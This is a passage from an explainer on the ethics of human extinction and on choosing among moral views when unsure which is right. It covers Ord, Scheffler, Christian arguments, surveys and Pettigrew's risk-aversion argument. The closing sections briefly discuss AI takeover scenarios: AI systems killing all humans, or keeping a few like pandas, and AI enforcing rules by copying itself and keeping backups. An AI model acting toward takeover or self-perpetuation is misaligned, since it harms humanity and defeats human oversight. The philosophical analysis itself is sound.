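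Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives three further reasons, summarised in EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk*. One appeals to the past. Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and those not yet born, because its aims take many generations to achieve. On this view, a generation that allowed an existential catastrophe might fail in a duty to everyone who came before. This is a duty to prevent extinction as well as not to cause it, but it is unclear how it compares with duties to people who can still suffer.

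Ord also applies the idea of virtue to civilisation as a whole, arguing that humanity shows too little patience, prudence and wisdom if it neglects threats to its own existence. This is a good criticism of humanity, but it gives individuals less guidance. A nurse who keeps nursing is no less patient or prudent for it, even if humanity would be more prudent to move some people into pandemic research.

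The last reason is cosmic significance. If humans are the only beings in the universe who can understand and respond to reasons, they may also be the universe's only chance to become more just or to understand itself. This is a reason to prevent extinction from any cause, including an asteroid. It could be enormously important, but it is weaker if intelligent life exists elsewhere or if another intelligent species could evolve on Earth.

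### Self, family and community

Samuel Scheffler argues that even egoists, who care only about their own good, have more reason than they think to worry about what happens after they die. If you learned that the world would end a year after your death, you would live just as long as before, but Scheffler thinks that much of what you do would lose its point. Someone searching for a cure for cancer, for instance, would have little reason to continue if nobody would be left to benefit. Pummer concludes that if Scheffler is right, each of us has very strong reason to reduce existential risk.

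This does not follow for an egoist. If a whole career lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, the egoist gains at most a millionth of what makes their life good, and could almost certainly gain more by choosing a career they enjoy. Scheffler's argument shows that our lives depend on other people's survival, but not that any one of us can do much to secure it. Pummer concedes that the case is harder to make for egoists who care only about pleasure, though he thinks their view is not minimally plausible.

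Scheffler's argument also gives us most reason to care about the next few generations. Relatedly, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations, while impartial reasons will probably come to favour ending it. Our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between these two kinds of reasons.

People who put their families first have a more direct reason to fear extinction, because it would kill their families. A parent can usually do far more for a child's safety by driving carefully than by donating to research on pandemics, but a government can protect millions of its own citizens at once. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme passes a cost-benefit test even when only American lives are counted, so Americans who care only about their compatriots have good reason to vote for it, even if they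 don't have good reason to donate to a similar cause.

It may also be reasonable to be partial towards our own time. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that if we cared as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries, our lives would be less authentic and less meaningful. He thinks this undermines the strongest versions of longtermism, but he finds it plausible that we should still do much more for the far future than we do now.

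### A Christian duty of care

Riedener's *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021) reaches a more demanding conclusion from Christian premises. It starts from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and covers only cases where humanity destroys itself and no other intelligence replaces it.

He gives three reasons why this would be a grave wrong. The first is that God has given humans natural ends, including having children and seeking the truth. Not everyone must have children, and Aquinas approved of celibacy, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. Extinction would make it fail permanently in this and every other earthly purpose. The second is pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. Humanity would have overestimated its control over its technology and, in effect, made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. The third is that humans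 are made in God's image and are the most valuable part of physical creation, so their loss would diminish the universe in a way that the loss of other creatures would not.

Riedener then considers whether good intentions would excuse us. Aquinas held that we may sometimes cause a harm that we foresee but do not intend, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence, provided the harm is proportionate to the good we seek and necessary for achieving it. Riedener compares developing dangerous technology without safeguards to speeding through a pedestrian crossing to get to a meeting on time. The driver does not mean to kill anyone but still fails to take due care. Since safety research and international agreements would sacrifice little of what the technology promises, he thinks humanity has a strict duty to pursue them. Christians may put their neighbours first when giving to charity, but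 Riedener does not think this weakens the duty to avoid killing. He also denies that people can make up for breaking that duty by doing good elsewhere.

This is a clear case of a duty not to cause extinction, and for humanity as a whole it comes close to a priority. What it requires of any one person is less clear, and Riedener sets that question aside. A farmer who has nothing to do with AI or nuclear weapons is hardly creating these risks, and could reasonably ask why a duty of care requires donations to AI safety. The duty also cannot be wholly exempt from weighing, since Riedener himself decides what counts as due care by comparing the harm risked with the good expected.

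Other Christians doubt that the far future is a human task. According to Riedener, the philosopher Dominic Roser suggests in their co-edited volume, *Effective Altruism and Religion*, that Christianity warrants giving up some control. A Christian commenter under Leech's post similarly suggested that God, rather than humanity, may be the one to decide how many people there should be. Leech answered that many Christians believe they are obliged to increase the population. He added that God might act through all of history, including human efforts, in which case Christians would have as much to do as anyone else. The commenter replied that humanity has arguably already fulfilled the command in Genesis to fill the earth. The commenter also argued that even if God does act through history, God can act in addition to humans, so Christians might have less reason than atheists to worry about extinction.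 The commenter still thought that the far future deserves more attention than it gets.

Riedener does not think that trust in God justifies taking less care over avoidable risks, though it may console believers about what they cannot prevent. He argues that Christians should check their brakes as carefully as everyone else, and that if God permits all the suffering we know of, God might permit extinction too. The Book of Revelation even describes a great war just before the end of the world.

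### What people believe

It is uncertain how many people hold any of these views strictly. The only study of real deontologists that Leech mentions covered about a thousand people in Sweden, a country he suspected was unusually consequentialist. But psychologists have asked people directly about extinction, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, but expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a similar comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, with about 2,500 members of the British and American public and British students. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but only about a quarter judged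 going from 80% of people dying to extinction to be worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% dying.

The proportion rose to nearly half when the catastrophes sterilised people instead of killing them, and to about three-quarters when survival would lead to a utopian future. The researchers concluded that people tend to focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. This fits Finneron-Burns's account better than Frick's, though the response to the utopian scenario suggests that many people also care about what humanity could become.

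In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, Coleman and colleagues report seven studies of how highly people prioritize preventing human extinction, with about 2,500 participants in the United States and China. People wanted society to devote far more resources to prevention, but saw it as one of several important issues, and reasoned arguments did little to change their minds. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. Participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention should become society's highest priority.

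## Deciding when unsure which moral view is right

Few people are certain which of these views is correct. Someone might lean towards a person-affecting view, suspect that the total view is partly right, and also believe in duties that neither explains. This is moral uncertainty, which is different from uncertainty about the facts. In *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, Pummer argues that moral uncertainty makes the case for preventing extinction much harder to reject.

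Pummer starts with an egoist who cares only about their own pleasure, and so has little reason to save the world. If the egoist is 90% sure of egoism and gives the other 10% to views on which extinction matters, Pummer thinks they still have "pretty strong reason" to reduce the risk. He adds that even if we are only 1% sure that the wellbeing of possible future people matters, reducing existential risk is arguably the most important thing in the world, because there could be trillions upon trillions of them.

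We can use expected value again here, applied to moral views instead of outcomes. For each option, we multiply its score on each view by our credence in that view (how likely we think it is to be correct), add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Suppose a donor is choosing between malaria nets and reducing extinction risk. On a view that counts only people alive now, nets score 10 and risk reduction scores 3. On the total view, nets still score 10, but risk reduction scores 1,000. If the donor gives these views 90% and 10% credence, the expected score is 10 for nets and 102.7 for risk reduction. Risk reduction scores higher because of the total view, even though the donor thinks that view is probably wrong. With these numbers, any credence in the total view above about 0.7% favors risk reduction, so Pummer's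 1% is enough.

Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that the more lives are at stake, the more this method favours whatever the total view recommends, even if we have low credence in that view. It also favours "critical level" views, on which an extra life is good only if its wellbeing is above a certain level.

Leech at first thought his argument had more force for morally uncertain people, because the more items on Oesterheld's list you think might be terminal goods, the more you would want to protect them all. He later decided that this doesn't follow. Someone who gives 50% credence to art and 50% to friendship has, in expectation, half of each at stake, which is no more than someone who is certain about art has. A longer list makes it more likely that extinction would destroy something valuable, but it doesn't increase the expected loss.

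Leech also pointed to deeper kinds of uncertainty. We may be unsure whether anything is good or bad at all, whether we must produce as much good as possible, or whether we should promote values or honour them. His argument assumes consequentialism, so it can't settle any of these questions.

### Views on which survival could be bad

Pummer's method has to include every moral view that has some credence, and on some views a long future is bad. Readers had such views in mind when they applied Leech's argument to bad things such as suffering and cruelty. Leech replied that few people make avoiding a bad thing their first priority. One reader accepted that most people would expect the good to outweigh the bad, unless they "haven't actually thought about it enough".

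Under moral uncertainty, a minority view can still matter a great deal. Suppose the donor moves 10 points of credence from the first view to a suffering-focused view, on which nets score 10 and risk reduction scores −1,000:

| View | Credence before | Credence after | Nets | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 90% | 80% | 10 | 3 |
| Total view | 10% | 10% | 10 | 1,000 |
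| Suffering-focused view | 0% | 10% | 10 | −1,000 |
| **Expected score before** | | | **10** | **102.7** |
| **Expected score after** | | | **10** | **2.4** |

Nets now win because the two views with the highest stakes cancel out. If the donor had moved only 5 points, risk reduction would still have scored about 52.6. So the result depends mostly on the balance between two views the donor thinks are unlikely, and hardly at all on the view they think is probably right.

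Pummer considers suffering-focused views "fairly implausible". But if 1% credence in the importance of future people is enough to make preventing extinction the top priority, a view can matter without being very plausible. His argument therefore depends on the claim that the future will probably be good. He is optimistic that it will be, but said that he did not have the best evidence and that the wellbeing of wild animals makes the question much harder.

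A score of −1,000 may also be too harsh. On the most extreme suffering-focused view, absolute negative utilitarianism, only suffering matters. Leech makes an exception for people who hold this view, but a commenter objected that they do want to reduce existential risk. Whatever makes extinction more likely probably also makes wars and pandemics more likely, and these leave survivors in misery. And if humanity died out, suffering could evolve again on Earth or exist on other planets, with nobody left to relieve it.

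Leech thought the first point made sense, but replied that the same reasoning leads to more extreme conclusions. If human extinction would not end all suffering, a catastrophe that kills more kinds of sentient beings would be better, and the end of the universe would be best. He believed that practically no negative utilitarian wants the universe to end, which suggested to him that they care about more than suffering. He also thought that abolishing suffering with biotechnology would probably be no harder than destroying everything, so even a strict negative utilitarian might work for a better future in practice.

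Other people accept that happiness matters but worry most about futures with astronomical amounts of suffering, known as s-risks. Leech calls work on s-risks admirable, and says his verdict on extinction could change if humanity seemed likely to spread wild ecosystems to other planets or run simulations of people who could suffer. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers suffering and extinction together partly because measures that reduce one risk may increase another.

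Survival can look bad even to people whose moral views don't focus on suffering. Many would say that a world of a hundred billion very happy people is close to the best possible, but that multiplying a hell's victims by ten makes it about ten times as bad. The Forethought paper *Beyond Existential Risk* works out what this implies. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, so a future that used all of them to produce misery would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the happy world is good. If the chance of such a future is greater than one in 10^22, survival has negative expected value. Hardly anyone would act on odds like these, which is a reason to distrust expected value reasoning as well as the conclusion.

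### Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

Pettigrew (2024), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, keeps the utilitarian's values but changes the rule for dealing with risk. Many people would rather have 40 units of something good for certain than toss a coin for 100 or nothing, although the coin toss gives 50 on average. On a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, this preference can be rational even if every unit is worth the same. Her theory lets a cautious person give bad outcomes more weight, and good outcomes less, than their probabilities alone would give them.

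Pettigrew imagines that humanity might live happily for a billion years, live miserably for a billion years, go extinct within a century, or have some middling future. The happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, and it is a hundred times more likely (one in 100,000 versus one in ten million). By ordinary expected value, preventing extinction is therefore worthwhile.

If someone values the coin toss about the same as a certain 35, Buchak's theory gives the miserable future a weight of about 15 in 100 million and the happy one only about 3 in 100 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so it makes this person's prospects worse. On this theory, they should prefer to fund a charity that would bring humanity to a peaceful end.

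Pettigrew suggests this may be true even for people who don't mind risk, because we should give extra weight to more cautious people when we choose for others. If the leader of a roped group of climbers can't consult the others, and knows that some would refuse a dangerous stretch, the leader should turn back. Pettigrew admits he doesn't know what to conclude overall, and hopes mainly to make people think harder about risk.

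Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case more simply, by the principle that we should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also argue that we can't always defer to future people's attitudes, because our choices affect who those people are. Suppose you could either have a child now, who would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child, who would grow up loving risk and certainly have a satisfactory life. The cautious child would favor waiting, and the risk-loving child would favor the gamble. So if you defer to the attitude of the child you have, you should always have had the other one. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, likewise denies that respect for other people's attitudes requires us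 to avoid risk on behalf of future generations.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's best reply is that even someone very averse to risk can work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever your attitude to risk, it is better to replace a chance of misery with a chance of happiness than with a chance of extinction. Peaceful extinction is also not a realistic option, because people will go on wanting children. Ways of hastening extinction such as war, engineered diseases and dangerous AI could leave survivors in a worse world.

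This is a convincing reason not to hasten extinction, but it doesn't give Pettigrew's cautious donor a reason to prevent it. Finding one requires rejecting Pettigrew's numbers or Buchak's theory. The theory is appealing because it fits ordinary attitudes to risk, yet few people would agree to end the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of dystopia. Pettigrew answers that ordinary expected value has strange results too. It could require letting a million people die to raise the chance of a billion-year future by one in 10^14.

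### Comparing stakes, or bargaining

The donor's answer also depends on how we compare the stakes on different views. The example gives nets a score of 10 on every view and measures risk reduction against that. This is reasonable for the total view and the present-people view, which agree about the value of saving a living child. It is much less clear how many malaria nets a broken promise is worth on a Kantian view, and some philosophers deny that comparing stakes across views makes sense.

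Another method is to give every view the same distance between its best and worst options. Nets then score 1 and risk reduction scores 0 on the present-people view, and the scores are reversed on the total view. With 90% credence in the present-people view and 10% in the total view, nets have an expected score of 0.9 and risk reduction has 0.1. This reverses the earlier answer, even though the donor's beliefs are the same. Pummer's 1% argument therefore depends on a scale on which trillions of possible lives make the total view's stakes enormous.

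That kind of scale can let extreme views dominate your decisions. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. You could think this theory almost certainly false and still have to arrange your life around it. Following only the view you find most likely avoids this problem, but then your choice depends on how finely you divide the views. If you are 90% sure of utilitarianism but split that equally among ten versions of it, each gets 9%, and you would follow egoism if you gave it 10%.

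Newberry and Ord prefer a moral parliament, an idea that Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain before they vote. They believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small groups. A view gets no extra delegates if it implies that more is at stake, so a view with 1% credence gets one delegate in a hundred, who may win a concession but can't set the whole agenda.

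In the donor's original case, 90 delegates would vote for nets and 10 for risk reduction. With a lottery, the first group would expect a score of 9.3 by its own standards, and the second would expect 109. Suppose someone proposes a pandemic programme that would stop both ordinary outbreaks and the worst ones. If it scores 9.5 on the present-people view and 600 on the total view, both groups would do better by voting for it than by holding the lottery.

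Gregory Lewis had something like this in mind when he estimated what reducing extinction risk is worth on person-affecting views. If the work is good on those views, even if not the best option, their delegates give up less by supporting it than if it were worthless, so it should get more support in the parliament as a whole.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) replaces the votes with a market. Each moral view has a representative, who gets a share of the money equal to the credence in that view and can spend it or make deals with the others. In one example, credence is split equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Without a deal, the utilitarian representative would fund fertility treatment and the anti-natalist would fund contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both think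 malaria nets are better than nothing, so they agree to spend all the money on nets. Representatives of the total and suffering-focused views in the donor's case could make a similar deal, perhaps to fund work on making the future less cruel, which is good according to both views.

A parliament can make inconsistent choices. If three views have equal credence, the delegates may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If they meet separately for each decision, they may also miss trades across decisions that would give a better result on every view. Settling a whole lifetime's choices at once would avoid missing these trades, but nobody could work out the result.

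### What AI might make permanent

If the quality of the future is easier to agree on than its length, then preventing extinction should not be the only aim. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes this case even for people who care mainly about the far future. It divides the effect of any action into two parts. If P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the value of the future if we do avoid it, the gain in expected value is

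(change in P) × (old K) + (new P) × (change in K).

In the paper's example, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% worse. If the future is worth 100 and we ignore all other risks, removing the extinction risk is a gain of 1 and making the future worse is a loss of 5.

We could ignore the second part if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or almost ideal. The paper argues that moral uncertainty makes such a split less likely. On some views, any decent civilisation that survives is close to ideal, while on others a civilisation's value depends on how much of its resources it uses well. Someone who gives credence to both should expect many futures to fall in between.

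This would not follow if the all-or-nothing views also had much higher stakes, because they would then dominate the average. The paper replies that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If a view on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than most can outweigh one on which they are ten times better, then a view with a ratio of a hundred thousand can outweigh both. The same reply counts against Pummer's 1% argument, which also lets high stakes make up for low credence.

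Improving the quality of the future is urgent because AI could make today's choices permanent. An AI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself, keep backups and check later versions against the original, so the constitution might last as long as civilisation. The paper considers this kind of lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. It suggests international agreements to delay artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can), and sharing control over it among countries and companies. It also proposes that major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and that nobody claim resources in space for now.

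Someone who is unsure about morality has good reason to support these measures, because they leave time to correct mistakes, though someone who is certain may prefer to lock in their own values while they can. Sharing power is also less attractive on suffering-focused views, since some groups given a share of space might use it cruelly.

### Could AI systems carry on what we value?

Leech's second premise is that the extinction of life would destroy whatever good we have in mind. An AI takeover might kill every human without destroying all of these goods. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that AI systems would continue civilisation, so someone who wanted only to preserve a civilisation of human origin would not work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend. Several goods on Oesterheld's list, such as knowledge, technology and complexity, don't obviously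 need humans. If AI systems were conscious, they might enjoy art and friendship too. On the total view, their happiness would count as much as ours, so a takeover could be much less bad than an asteroid that left nothing behind.

But AI successors might not be conscious or want any of these things. The paper's examples of existential catastrophe include a superintelligence that creates almost nothing of value and keeps a few humans alive, as we have done with giant pandas. If developers fail to make an AI system care about human lives, we would be lucky if it cared about art or kindness. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI successors would preserve the full value of a human future, and otherwise expects nothing of value. On that estimate, a takeover would still lose 90% of that value in expectation.

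If only existing people count, AI successors make no difference, since 8 billion people would die either way. Successors also wouldn't make up for the loss of humanity if, as Frick suggests, humanity is valuable for its own sake. So the total view, which usually provides the strongest case against extinction, also makes the harm of an AI takeover depend most on what comes afterwards. On suffering-focused views, successors might make things worse, because they could suffer in far greater numbers than humans ever have.

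### Suspicious convergence

Lewis shares Leech's distrust of convenient convergence. Commenting on his own estimate, he said we should be suspicious if reducing extinction risk also turned out to be the most cost-effective cause on person-affecting views. People took up this cause mainly because of the enormous number of future lives, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were also the best choice for those who give future lives no weight.

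Many views agree that extinction would be bad, which is not suspicious, because almost everything people value depends on someone being alive. Agreement that preventing extinction is the top priority is more suspicious, especially when the people who report it already work on the problem. Lewis therefore deserves credit for reporting an estimate of "good but not the best", and Leech for publishing a long list of people who can ignore his argument.
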